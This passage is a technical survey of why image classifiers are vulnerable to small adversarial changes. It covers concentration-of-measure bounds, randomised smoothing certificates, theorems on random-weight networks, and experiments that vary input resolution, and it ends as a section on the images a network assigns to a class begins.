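Real images are not spread uniformly over a sphere, but a generative network can produce realistic ones from random numbers. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that such a network generates every image from a vector z of k independent Gaussian numbers. They also assumed that the network is smooth, which in the simplest version means that a change of length r in z changes the image by at most Lr, for some constant L.

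A classifier of images is then also a classifier of the vectors z. For Gaussian vectors, the set that grows the least when enlarged is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. If no class contains more than half of the images, the share of images whose prediction changes within a distance η is therefore at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

With η = 2L this is 83%. The formula doesn't contain k, but the typical length of z is about √k. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as z, and L stays fixed, the necessary change shrinks relative to the image as k grows.

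The limit gets tighter as the number of classes grows. If all classes are equally common, half of the vectors lie within 0.67 of a different prediction when there are two classes, within 0.36 when there are ten, and within 0.20 when there are a thousand. The proof also shows that if two classifiers rarely disagree, most images have a single change that alters both predictions, which is one reason attacks can carry over from one network to another.

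Fawzi and colleagues compared the limit with real networks on two image collections, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers), using a generator with k = 100 for each. The table shows how large a change is enough to alter the label of a quarter of the images, as a percentage of the average image length. The limit column applies to any classifier, and the other two columns give the sizes of the changes an attack found.

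| Images and network | Limit | Found among generated images | Found among all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 36% | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 10% | 0.59% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet with adversarial training | 10% | 0.83% | 0.2% |

Changes 500 times smaller than the limit are enough to alter the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's classifications, and changes 50 times smaller are enough for the adversarially trained network. Part of the gap may come from a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. That estimate does not affect the limit on changes to the generator's input, z, which is only about five times the change that the attack found for either network. Even so, the theorem does not explain most of the fragility of ordinary networks.

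The proof would also apply to human vision. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if small changes can't fool people, natural images can't come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

### Classes spread over a cube

Shafahi and colleagues worked directly with pixel values between 0 and 1, so that an image is a point in a cube with d dimensions. Each class has a probability density, and U is its largest value. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, the smallest possible, and a class spread evenly over a tenth of the cube has U = 10. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to no more than half of the cube. With a probability of at least

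1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε),

a random member of that class is either already on the wrong side or has an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance of ε. (The paper's simplified formula has −2πε² in the exponent, but the inequality behind it gives −πε².)

The proof bounds the volume of the safe region, which contains the points that the classifier labels correctly and that lie farther than ε from any point it labels differently. By concentration of measure, this volume is at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε), however the classifier divides the cube. The share of a class's probability in this region can exceed the volume, but by at most a factor of U.

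For U = 1 and ε = 1, the formula gives 99.3% in any number of dimensions, although two random points of the cube are typically 22.6 apart at the size of a CIFAR-10 image and 158 apart at 224 by 224. But U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly over the cube, and real classes are nowhere near that. For ε = 1.74, the ℓ2 length of a shift of 8/255 in every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image, the bound drops to zero once U exceeds about 146,000. U reaches that value if the class is absent from just 0.4% of the range of each of the 3,072 coordinates. If the class is confined to half the range of each coordinate, U is 2³⁰⁷², and the bound is zero until ε reaches about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points of the cube.

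Neighbouring pixels in real images are also strongly correlated, which makes U larger still. Even exact copies of pixels, the extreme case, need not make a linear classifier easier to attack, and Shafahi and colleagues prove the same for the best possible classifier. Replacing each pixel of an MNIST image with a b × b block of identical pixels increases the best attainable ℓ2 robustness exactly b-fold, and U rises as fast as the exponential term falls. They conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

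The same formula holds for attacks of limited ℓ∞ norm, but at ε = 8/255 it gives a negative number even for U = 1, so it is uninformative. The result also requires the classifier to assign a class to every point of the cube. A classifier that can answer "don't know" could assign classes only within small regions, although an attacker could still push images out of them.

### Noise around a single image

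The theorems so far concern the distribution of all images. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies the same geometry to noisy copies of a single image. These copies follow a Gaussian distribution, which removes the need to assume how photographs are distributed.

Suppose that a classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour image wrong when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 is added to every coordinate. If the boundary is flat, an error occurs when the component of the noise towards the boundary exceeds the distance to it. That component is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, so a 1% error rate means that the boundary is 2.33 × 0.1 ≈ 0.23 away. The noise itself has a length of about 39, which is 167 times that distance. For a flat boundary to be 2.5 away, about the length of the average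 "ostrich" change, the error rate under this noise would have to be below 10⁻¹³⁷, which is too low for any test to confirm.

For boundaries of other shapes, the Gaussian version of Lévy's result guarantees that at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, but it doesn't limit how far the clean image is from one. For example, a classifier might be wrong only about the 1% of copies that lie farther than 38.96 from the original. A typical noisy copy would then be about 0.16 from an error, but the clean image would be almost 39 away. Errors in noise therefore imply an adversarial example near the clean image only if the boundary there is roughly flat.

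#### Randomised smoothing

The half-space is also the worst case for a defence, which makes it possible to prove that a classifier is robust. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to turn any classifier into one that returns the class the original gives most often to noisy copies of the image.

Suppose that a share p of the noisy copies gets class A, and an attacker moves the image by a distance r. The share falls fastest if the region labelled A is a half-space and the attacker moves straight out of it, and then Φ⁻¹(p) falls by r/σ. Class A keeps more than half of the votes, and so wins, as long as

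r < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With p = 99% and σ = 0.1, no change shorter than 0.23 can alter the vote. This lower limit equals the earlier upper limit on the distance from most noisy copies to the original classifier's nearest error.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it from many noisy copies of the input. If the network gives 100,000 copies the same label, p is above 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed distance is 3.8σ. More noise extends the guarantee but makes the images harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer for 49% of ImageNet test images under any change with ℓ2 length below 0.5. A shift of 8/255 in every coordinate has an ℓ2 length 24 times that limit.

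#### Stable to noise, open to attack

An extremely low error rate guarantees little robustness, as the two overlapping balls of Sutton and colleagues show. The flat boundary between the balls misclassifies fewer than one point in 10⁸², yet a chosen change of about 0.05 is enough to cross it. Gilmer's formula also gives a limit of about 0.05 at that error rate, so a boundary of another shape with as few errors could hardly be more robust.

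As the input dimension d grows, the probability that a random change of fixed length crosses the boundary falls exponentially, while the length of the chosen change stays at 0.05. Randomised smoothing doesn't contradict this, because its guarantee applies only to the vote over noisy copies of the input, and only for changes much shorter than the noise.

### Parameters and the Lipschitz constant

Concentration also limits how smooth a network can be if it fits its training data very closely. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function with p parameters that fits n training examples in d dimensions below the noise level of their labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

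√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The law rests on three assumptions:

- The inputs come from one distribution, or a mixture of not too many, in which every function with Lipschitz constant K stays within about K/√d of its average for nearly all inputs. The sphere of radius 1 has this property.
- The labels contain some randomness that the inputs don't determine, and the function fits part of it.
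- The parameters have limited size, and the output doesn't change extremely fast when they change.

The law follows from a counting argument. A smooth function is nearly constant on such inputs, so the chance that one fixed function with Lipschitz constant K matches the noise in n labels is about exp(−nd/K²), ignoring constants. The third assumption limits a family with p parameters to roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/K², which rearranges to the law.

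About n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but the network's Lipschitz constant must then be around √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images, √d is about 55. Keeping the constant near 1 takes about nd parameters, or 154 million for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

The law gives a lower bound on a function's steepest slope anywhere, which may be in a place that few images come near, so it doesn't prove that typical images have adversarial examples. A large number of parameters makes a smooth network possible under the law but doesn't guarantee one. The law also relies on concentration of the inputs, as the theorems for spheres and cubes do.

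### When robust classifiers can exist

The first theorem in *Adversarial Examples Might Be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) states that a classifier can be robust to changes of a given size only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as d grows. The rate at which the volume must shrink depends on the size of the changes.

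Concentration of measure means that, in high dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that covers at least half of the space. At least one class's label covers no more than half of the space, so the other labels together cover at least half, and almost every point lies close to them. Robust members of that class must therefore lie in the small volume that is not close to the other labels.

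Localisation is necessary but not sufficient, because two thin classes may lie right next to each other. The second theorem therefore also requires the classes to be separated. It assumes that each class k has a small set Sₖ containing nearly all of it, and that hardly any of a class lies within 2ε of another class's set. A classifier can then give label k to everything within ε of Sₖ. An image in Sₖ that moves by at most ε stays within ε of Sₖ, and it can come within ε of another class's set only if it started within 2ε of that set, which few images do.

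Gilmer's spheres meet both conditions. They have no volume and lie 0.3 apart, so a classifier that checks whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 stays correct under every change shorter than 0.15. This is consistent with the theorem about errors on the spheres, which applies only to classifiers that misclassify some points.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues report that classes of photographs are strongly localised. If so, U grows exponentially with d and Shafahi's bound places no limit on robustness to the changes that matter, so the theorems don't rule out a robust classifier of photographs. Pal's construction doesn't provide one, however, because it requires knowing the set that each class occupies, and nobody can specify that set for cats or ostriches.

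## Theorems about networks with random weights

Training starts from random weights, so an untrained network is a random function of its input. Several groups have proved that almost every such network has an adversarial example close to any given input, and that following the gradient finds it. An untrained network has no correct answers, so an adversarial example here means a nearby input to which the network gives a different answer. Unlike the theorems about spheres and cubes, these results assume nothing about how the data are spread, so they also cover tasks that some other classifier solves robustly. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, consider these the interesting cases, because people solve such tasks without being fooled.

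### Why one gradient step is enough

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, set out the argument for a network with k hidden units:

f(x) = (1/√k) · (a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + a_kφ(w_k·x)).

The sign of f(x) is the predicted class, and φ is the activation function, such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU). Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and each coordinate of wᵢ is Gaussian with variance 1/d. The input has length √d, so its coordinates have a root-mean-square size of 1.

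1. The output is of order one. Each wᵢ·x is a standard Gaussian number, so each term has a size of about one. Because the signs are random, k terms add up to only about √k, which the factor 1/√k cancels. With ReLUs, the typical size of f(x) is 0.71.
2. The gradient also has a length of order one, since it is a similar sum of vectors wᵢ of length about 1. With ReLUs, its length is again 0.71.
3. The gradient barely changes nearby. For a smooth φ, the curvature of f in any fixed direction is about 1/d, and even in the worst direction it is only about 1/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. A move of length r therefore changes the gradient by at most about r/√d.
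4. The output therefore changes almost linearly along the gradient, and a step of length |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖ brings it to zero. A slightly longer step changes its sign.

With ReLUs, the length in the last step is below 2 for about 95% of random networks. A step of length 2 is 3.6% of the input's length for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.5% for a 224 by 224 image.

The third step needs a different proof for ReLUs, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. But a change of length 1 to a CIFAR-10 image, chosen without regard to the weights, switches only about 0.6% of the units.

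The same reasoning works when the limit is on the change to each coordinate. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) proved in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient grows as √d, where d is the number of inputs, in untrained networks of almost every common feedforward design. An attacker who changes every coordinate by ε can therefore raise the loss by an amount proportional to ε√d. This growth is slower than the linear explanation's prediction, which was proportional to d, because standard random weights shrink as 1/√d.

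This result also answers Tanay and Griffin's objection for untrained networks. They pointed out that the score can grow as fast as the attacker's shift when the weights line up with the image. Random weights don't line up with anything, so the score stays at order one while the shift grows. Training lines the weights up with the data, so the answer may not hold for trained networks.

### Extensions to other networks

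Daniely and Schacham gave the first proof that following the gradient leads to an adversarial example at this distance. They assumed that each layer is much narrower than the one before. When a random matrix maps many inputs to few outputs, a modest change to the inputs can move the output in any direction, even if ReLUs block a large share of the inputs. The gradient is therefore not small anywhere near x, and an attack that follows it in tiny steps must reach the other class.

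Bubeck and colleagues dropped the assumption about width for networks with one hidden layer. They found that the attacker doesn't need to compute the gradient in the ReLU case, because the direction a₁w₁ + … + a_kw_k works for almost every input. About half of the units are on at any input, so the gradient is the sum of about half of these terms. The cosine between the gradient and the fixed direction is about 0.71, so a step along the fixed direction needs to be only about 1.4 times as long as a step along the gradient.

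Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the argument to any fixed number of layers in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021). They wrote the change in the gradient between two nearby inputs as a sum with one term per layer. Each term is due to the units that switch on or off in that layer, and they showed that every term is small.

The earlier proofs left open whether exponentially wide networks are more robust. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) showed that they are not. The paper proved that f is nearly linear around x along the gradient, rather than in every direction. This is difficult because the gradient depends on the same random weights as f. But whether a first-layer unit is on depends only on its weight vector's component along x, so the other components are still random and can be averaged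 over.

Image classifiers are usually convolutional, so they apply the same small set of weights at every position. This leaves far fewer independent random numbers for the proofs to use. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) solved this problem by splitting the image into frequencies, which a convolution treats separately, and bounding how much each layer can stretch each frequency. They proved that one step of constant length changes the answer with probability at least 95%. They also note that this distance is essentially the smallest possible, since even a random linear classifier needs a change of about ‖x‖/√d.

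| Theorem | Hidden layers | Width | Activation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | Fixed number | Each layer much narrower than the last | ReLU | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | One | Less than exponential in d | ReLU or smooth | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | Fixed number | No layer extremely narrow compared with the widest | ReLU | One step |
| Montanari and Wu | One or more | Any large width | Almost any | One step |
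| Daniely and Mehalel | Fixed number, convolutional | Little growth from layer to layer | Smooth, not ReLU | One step |

### How differences pass through the layers

Most of these theorems fix the number of layers. To see why depth matters, we can follow a small difference between two inputs through a random network with very wide layers. Poole et al. and Schoenholz et al. developed this approach in 2016.

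Let each weight have variance v/n, where n is the number of inputs to the unit, and leave out biases. Let q be the mean squared input to the units of one layer, and let Δ be the mean squared difference between those inputs for two nearly identical images. In the next layer, these become

q′ = v · E[φ(z)²] and Δ′ = v · E[φ′(z)²] · Δ,

where z is a Gaussian number with variance q, E is the average over z, and φ′ is the slope of φ. A ReLU passes half of its inputs and blocks the other half, so E[φ(z)²] is q/2 and E[φ′(z)²] is 1/2. Both quantities are therefore multiplied by v/2 at every layer.

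The critical value is v = 2, which means a variance of 2/n per weight. With smaller weights, the signal and the difference both fade with depth, and with larger weights, both grow without limit. Their ratio stays the same in either case, so the choice of v doesn't affect how large a change is needed to flip the answer. The theorems for ReLU networks can therefore use a variance of 1/n.

With an activation function that levels off, such as tanh, the signal can't grow beyond a certain size, but the squared length of a small difference is still multiplied by v · E[φ′(z)²] at each layer. If this factor is 1.5, the length of the difference grows 58-fold over 20 layers, unless the difference first becomes as large as the signal. Such a network amplifies random noise as well as chosen changes. A ReLU network doesn't amplify small random differences relative to the signal, so layer-by-layer growth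 can't explain why it is fragile. In a wide ReLU network, a chosen change has a large effect because it reaches the last layer much better aligned with the output weights than a random change does.

Larger differences shrink relative to the signal. If two inputs to a wide random ReLU layer are at an angle θ, the angle θ′ between the outputs follows from

cos θ′ = (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/π.

Two perpendicular inputs are 71 degrees apart after one layer, 29 degrees after ten and about 5 degrees after a hundred. A very deep network thus gives nearly the same output for all inputs of the same length. Bartlett and colleagues proved that when depth grows as a suitable power of the input dimension d, adversarial examples disappear because the function is essentially constant. The formula suggests that a single gradient step stops producing adversarial examples at a depth of roughly 3π√d, or about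 500 layers for a CIFAR-10 image.

### Random perturbations of ReLU networks

*Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data* (Kůrková, 2026) considers random changes to the input instead of deliberately chosen ones. Its theorem holds for any weights, trained or random. A fully connected ReLU network divides the input space into regions with flat faces and gives the same answer throughout each region. If the input has d dimensions, a random change of length r crosses a face at distance a with probability at most exp(−a²d/(2r²)). For a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3072), with a = 1 and r = 10, this probability is less than one in four million.

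A region has at most as many faces as the network has units, n. The probability that a random change alters the answer is therefore at most

n · exp(−a²d/(2r²)),

where a is now the distance to the nearest face. Kůrková concludes that random testing is unlikely to reveal adversarial examples in high dimensions if n grows no faster than a power of d.

Sutton and colleagues' measurements support that conclusion, but the bound is too weak to explain them. The faces include every place where a unit switches, even if the network's answer stays the same. A large network has a face very close to almost every input. With 10,000 random units in the first layer, the nearest face is typically about 0.0001 away from an input of length 55. The bound then gives no information about random changes longer than about 0.0016.

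Kůrková also used the regions to test a conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are like the rational numbers, which come arbitrarily close to every number. This can't be literally true for ReLU networks, because the number of faces is finite, so almost every input has a small ball around it in which the network's answer doesn't change.

### Networks trained by gradient descent

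Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks remain nearly linear around their inputs. The changes that fool trained networks are at least compatible in size with the theorems. The predicted length, ‖x‖/√d, is the root-mean-square value of the input's coordinates, so it is at most 1 for pixels between 0 and 1. The attacks of Sutton and colleagues and the average "ostrich" change had lengths of that order.

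Daniely and Schacham compared the prediction with experiment more directly. They trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits, after scaling the images so that the predicted length of a change that flips the answer was about 1. For most of 1,000 images, gradient descent on the pixels flipped the answer within a few units of length. This agrees with the prediction only in order of magnitude, and similar lengths could have other explanations.

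Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that trained networks have very different gradients on training and test images. They suggest that, away from the training data, a network's gradients may return to being like those of an untrained network.

Random starting weights can survive training, as in the example of copied pixels. This happens whenever all training images lie in a subspace with fewer than d dimensions. The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so gradient descent never changes the part of the vector perpendicular to the subspace. That part affects the network's output only when an attacker moves an image out of the subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that trained two-layer networks are fragile in this setting.

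#### Fragility that training creates

Training can also produce fragility. Suppose k training inputs of length √d are all perpendicular to each other, with half in each of two classes. The linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from them has weights proportional to the sum of the inputs in one class minus the sum of those in the other. Its boundary is √(d/k) from each input. Any two inputs are √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the class of the nearest training input tolerates changes of up to √(d/2), which is five times √(d/k) when k = 50.

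Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir proved in 2022 that training can produce a fragile two-layer ReLU network even though a robust one exists for the same data. Their proof assumes that gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size shrinks to zero, reaches a network that classifies every training example correctly. According to Montanari and Wu, the proof covers at most about √d training examples, where d is the input dimension. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, that is about 55 examples, compared with the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set.

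Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to data that form clusters. Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Compression Is the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility*, point out that the cluster centres must still be nearly perpendicular. This assumption is doubtful for photographs, because photographs of different classes share brightness, backgrounds and textures.

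### Feature compression

Gao and colleagues argue that the gap between random and chosen changes can't be what makes neural networks fragile, because the best possible classifier has one too. They compare the smallest change that fools a network with the smallest that fools the best possible classifier.

In Gao and colleagues' simplest example, each of d classes has one training point whose d coordinates are standard Gaussian numbers. Any two points are about √(2d) apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest point tolerates changes of up to about 0.71√d. If a linear network's output for each class is exactly 1 on that class's point and 0 on the others, the weight vector for a class must be perpendicular to the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one possible direction. The class's own point has length about √d, but its component along that direction is a single Gaussian number, typically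 about 1. The output for the class depends only on this component, so a change whose length doesn't grow with d is enough to make the network misclassify the point. They call this feature compression.

The effect depends on having as many points as dimensions. With half as many, each point has a component of about √(d/2) perpendicular to all the others. If the network uses the smallest weights that fit the points, a point must move about 0.5√d before the network misclassifies it, which is 71% of the distance needed with the nearest-point classifier. Gao and colleagues also prove a version with 2ᵈ points in two classes, but that network is also linear and fits every point exactly.

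For nonlinear networks, they give a more general argument. Let g be the difference between the scores of two classes. Along a straight line from an image of one class to the nearest image of the other, g changes at a rate of ‖∇g‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the gradient and the line. An attacker who follows the gradient changes g at the full rate of ‖∇g‖. If the gradient's length stays about the same, the attacker can produce the same change in g over a distance of about the line's length times the average of cos θ. Feature compression in this sense means that cos θ is small, and the argument doesn't explain why training should make it small.

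The experiments compare the predicted length of the attack with the length of a successful attack, both measured as fractions of half the distance between the two images.

| Network | Images | Predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | Five MNIST 7s, changed to 1s | 0.28 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.82 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Four ImageNet photographs of springer spaniels, changed to Afghan hounds | 0.035 to 0.081 | 0.059 to 0.072 |

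The predictions are close for four of the five MNIST images. For ImageNet, the predictions have the right order of magnitude, but the attacks on the two photographs with the lowest predictions were no shorter than those on the other two. All four successful attacks had almost the same length, between 5.80 and 5.87, which may reflect the attack's step size rather than the distance to the boundary.

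The ImageNet fractions are also far larger than in the linear example, where the fraction is on the order of 1/√d, or 0.0026 for a 224 by 224 image. On these measurements, the trained network is much less fragile relative to the assumed best classifier than the linear example suggests, though a stronger attack might find shorter changes. Half the distance between two photographs is also only a rough estimate of the change the best classifier could tolerate, since the midpoint is a blend of two dogs and not a photograph of either.

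## Experiments on the dimension of the input

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published an experiment that tested whether larger inputs make networks easier to fool by changing only the resolution of the same pictures. Comparing a network for small digits with one for large photographs can't show this, because the pictures and the classes differ as well as the size.

### The same images at four resolutions

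They used three collections of images:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds of 15 kinds.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images from ten image generators, and the task is to tell which generator made an image.

The experiments used every image shrunk to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, so the number of coordinates d ranges from 12,288 to 480,000, a factor of 39.

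Three of their four architectures, MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50, were convolutional networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The fourth combined a small new classifier with the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with captions. They trained four versions of each architecture: an ordinary one, one also trained on attacked images (adversarial training), and two that first cleaned up the input, one by JPEG compression and the other by denoising. They trained a separate network of each version for every resolution and collection, 192 networks in total.

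For every image that a network classified correctly, an attack searched for the smallest change that made the network give a wrong answer. The reported figures are the per-pixel distortions that were enough to make the network misclassify 90% of these images. As with any attack, these figures are upper bounds on the distortion needed, because the search can miss smaller changes that would also work.

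This distortion fell as the resolution rose. Between 64 and 400 pixels a side, it fell by factors of 5 to 28 on Food-30 and 6 to 342 on ResynthDB across all 16 combinations of architecture and defence. For the most robust network at each resolution, it fell about 15-fold on VegSeed, 6-fold on Food-30 and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB. Adversarial training produced the most robust network in 11 of the 12 cases. The low-resolution networks were usually less accurate on unaltered images, so under very weak attacks the high-resolution networks could still classify more images correctly.

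### Easier by which measure?

For the ordinary CLIP-based classifier on VegSeed, the conclusion depends on how the size of the distortion is measured. The ℓ2 length is the square root of the per-pixel distortion times d, which at the lowest resolution is √(1.74 × 10⁻⁶ × 12,288) ≈ 0.15.

| Pixels per side | Coordinates | Per-pixel distortion | Root-mean-square change, in brightness steps of 1/255 | ℓ2 length |
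|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 9.02 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 3.66 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.11 | 0.29 |

As the resolution increases, the per-pixel distortion falls tenfold, while the length of the change nearly doubles. An attacker limited to a root-mean-square change of 0.2 brightness steps could defeat 90% of the images at the two higher resolutions but not at the two lower ones. An attacker limited to a change of length 0.2 could do so only at the lowest resolution.

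Two cases from earlier sections help to interpret these numbers. Suppose images grow from 64 to 400 pixels a side. If a classifier treats the extra pixels as copies of the old ones, as in Tanay and Griffin's argument, the change needed to fool it becomes 6.25 times as long, and the distortion per pixel stays the same. In a network with random weights, the length stays roughly the same and the distortion per pixel falls 39-fold. All 16 combinations on Food-30 lie between these two cases, with the necessary change growing longer and its distortion per pixel falling.

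The results on ResynthDB were different. For MobileNet and ResNet-50, the length fell in seven of the eight combinations and stayed the same in the eighth, so by both measures larger images were easier to attack, or at least no harder. For EfficientNet and CLIP, the length rose in all eight. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension may matter more when a task depends on weak cues. The traces that identify a generator are probably in the fine detail, which shrinking removes. If so, a network for large images can use different features from one for small images, and the experiment changes the task as well as d.

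Per-pixel distortion is the more natural measure for comparing an attack with the images. Two photographs that differ by a given amount per pixel are 6.25 times as far apart at 400 pixels a side as at 64. Relative to that distance, the change needed to fool the CLIP-based classifier at 400 pixels is less than a third of what it is at 64.

#### Resizing inside the CLIP-based classifier

The CLIP encoder accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the classifier resizes every image to that size by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels. The encoder's input therefore has 150,528 coordinates at all four resolutions, and only the number of coordinates that the attacker can change differs.

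Resizing an image barely alters the per-pixel size of a smooth change, one that varies little between neighbouring pixels. If the changes in the table were smooth, the encoder would receive a change of length 0.51 from the 64-pixel images and 0.16 from the 400-pixel images. The encoder's input dimension is the same at every resolution, so it can't explain this threefold fall. More likely causes are that larger images allow finer patterns, that small images look blurred when enlarged, and that each resolution has its own trained classifier on top of the encoder.

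The drop in distortion at the last step, from 256 to 400 pixels, may be largely an effect of the resizing. Simple bilinear interpolation computes each of the encoder's pixels from the four nearest image pixels, so a fine pattern needs about the same length at either resolution to change the encoder's input by a given amount. Spreading the same squared length over 2.4 times as many pixels reduces the per-pixel distortion 2.4-fold, and the measured reduction is 2.1-fold. This explanation fails if the software averages over a wider area when it shrinks an image, as some software does. The CLIP results are therefore weak evidence about the effect of a network's own input dimension. The convolutional networks provide better evidence, since the study describes no such resizing for them.

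### The volume of a class

Shafahi's theorem predicts that larger images are easier to attack, but only if each class is spread widely over the cube of possible images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption. For each class, they found the principal components of its images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then took the smallest box with sides in these directions that holds every image, and computed

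λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

The volume is e^(−λd), and a typical side of the box is e^(−λ) long, compared with 1 for the cube.

| | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all images | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Food-30, all images | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
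| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all images | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

The box around an average VegSeed class has a typical side of 0.45 at 32 by 32 pixels and 0.05 at 96 by 96, and its volume falls from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ to about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁴¹. A box around all the images in a collection is also tiny, so most of this localisation is common to all its images, and a smaller part separates one class from another.

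The box has zero volume unless there are more images than coordinates. The researchers therefore used low resolutions, and they flipped, rotated, cropped and compressed the originals until each class had at least 30,000 images. An image of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 coordinates, so 30,000 images are barely enough, and having too few makes the box look thinner than it is. For Gaussian data, this error would add about 0.4 to λ, while the measured rise for VegSeed was 2.1. The true error could be larger, because the altered copies of one photograph resemble each other.

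Even a much smaller λ would make the theorem uninformative. If a class lies in a box of volume e^(−λd), the largest value of its density, U, is at least e^(λd). With γ for the per-pixel distortion, the share of images that are misclassified or have an adversarial example is then, according to the theorem, at least

1 − e^(d(λ − πγ))/(2π√(dγ)).

This lower bound on the share is negative, and therefore uninformative, unless πγ is about as large as λ. The smallest λ is 0.66, for pizza at 32 by 32 pixels, which would require a γ of about 0.21. Two random points of the cube differ by only 0.17 on average in the same measure. For VegSeed at 64 by 64 pixels, λ is 1.82 and the largest distortion needed for any of the networks was 6.67 × 10⁻⁴, so the lower bound is about −10⁹⁷⁰⁰.

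Pal's conditions for a robust classifier also include well-separated classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this separation generally infeasible to check for real images. They leave open whether high-resolution images are easier to attack because of geometry, the data or the networks.

### Attacks with a chosen target

A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended Shafahi's theorem to this case. If the classifier gives the target label to at least a share V₀ of the cube, the attacker needs an extra length of at most about √(ln(1/V₀)/π), whatever d is. For 30 classes that divide the cube equally, this bound is 1.04. The proof relies on the same assumption about the density of the classes, so the theorem has the same weakness for real images.

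In the experiments, targeted attacks needed more per-pixel distortion than untargeted attacks, but they were feasible in practice for every pair of original and target classes. The table shows how many times more they needed, again for 90% success against the most robust networks.

| | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average target | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| VegSeed, hardest target | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
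| Food-30, average target | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Food-30, hardest target | 5.5 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| ResynthDB, average target | 3.5 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| ResynthDB, hardest target | 6.5 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 6.5 |

The ratio falls on VegSeed and Food-30, as the theorem predicts, but on ResynthDB it returns to its starting level or above. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues note that the ResynthDB ratios are sensitive to numerical fluctuations because the changes are so small. The result also depends on the measure. On Food-30, where the ratio falls, the extra ℓ2 length for an average target rises from 1.7 at the lowest resolution to 3.2 at the highest, whereas the theorem allows for a constant amount.

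### The images that a network assigns to a class

Photographs of cats occupy a tiny part of the cube, but a classifier has to label every point of it. Salvatore and colleagues asked in March 2026 how much of the cube a network confidently labels "cat". They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%.

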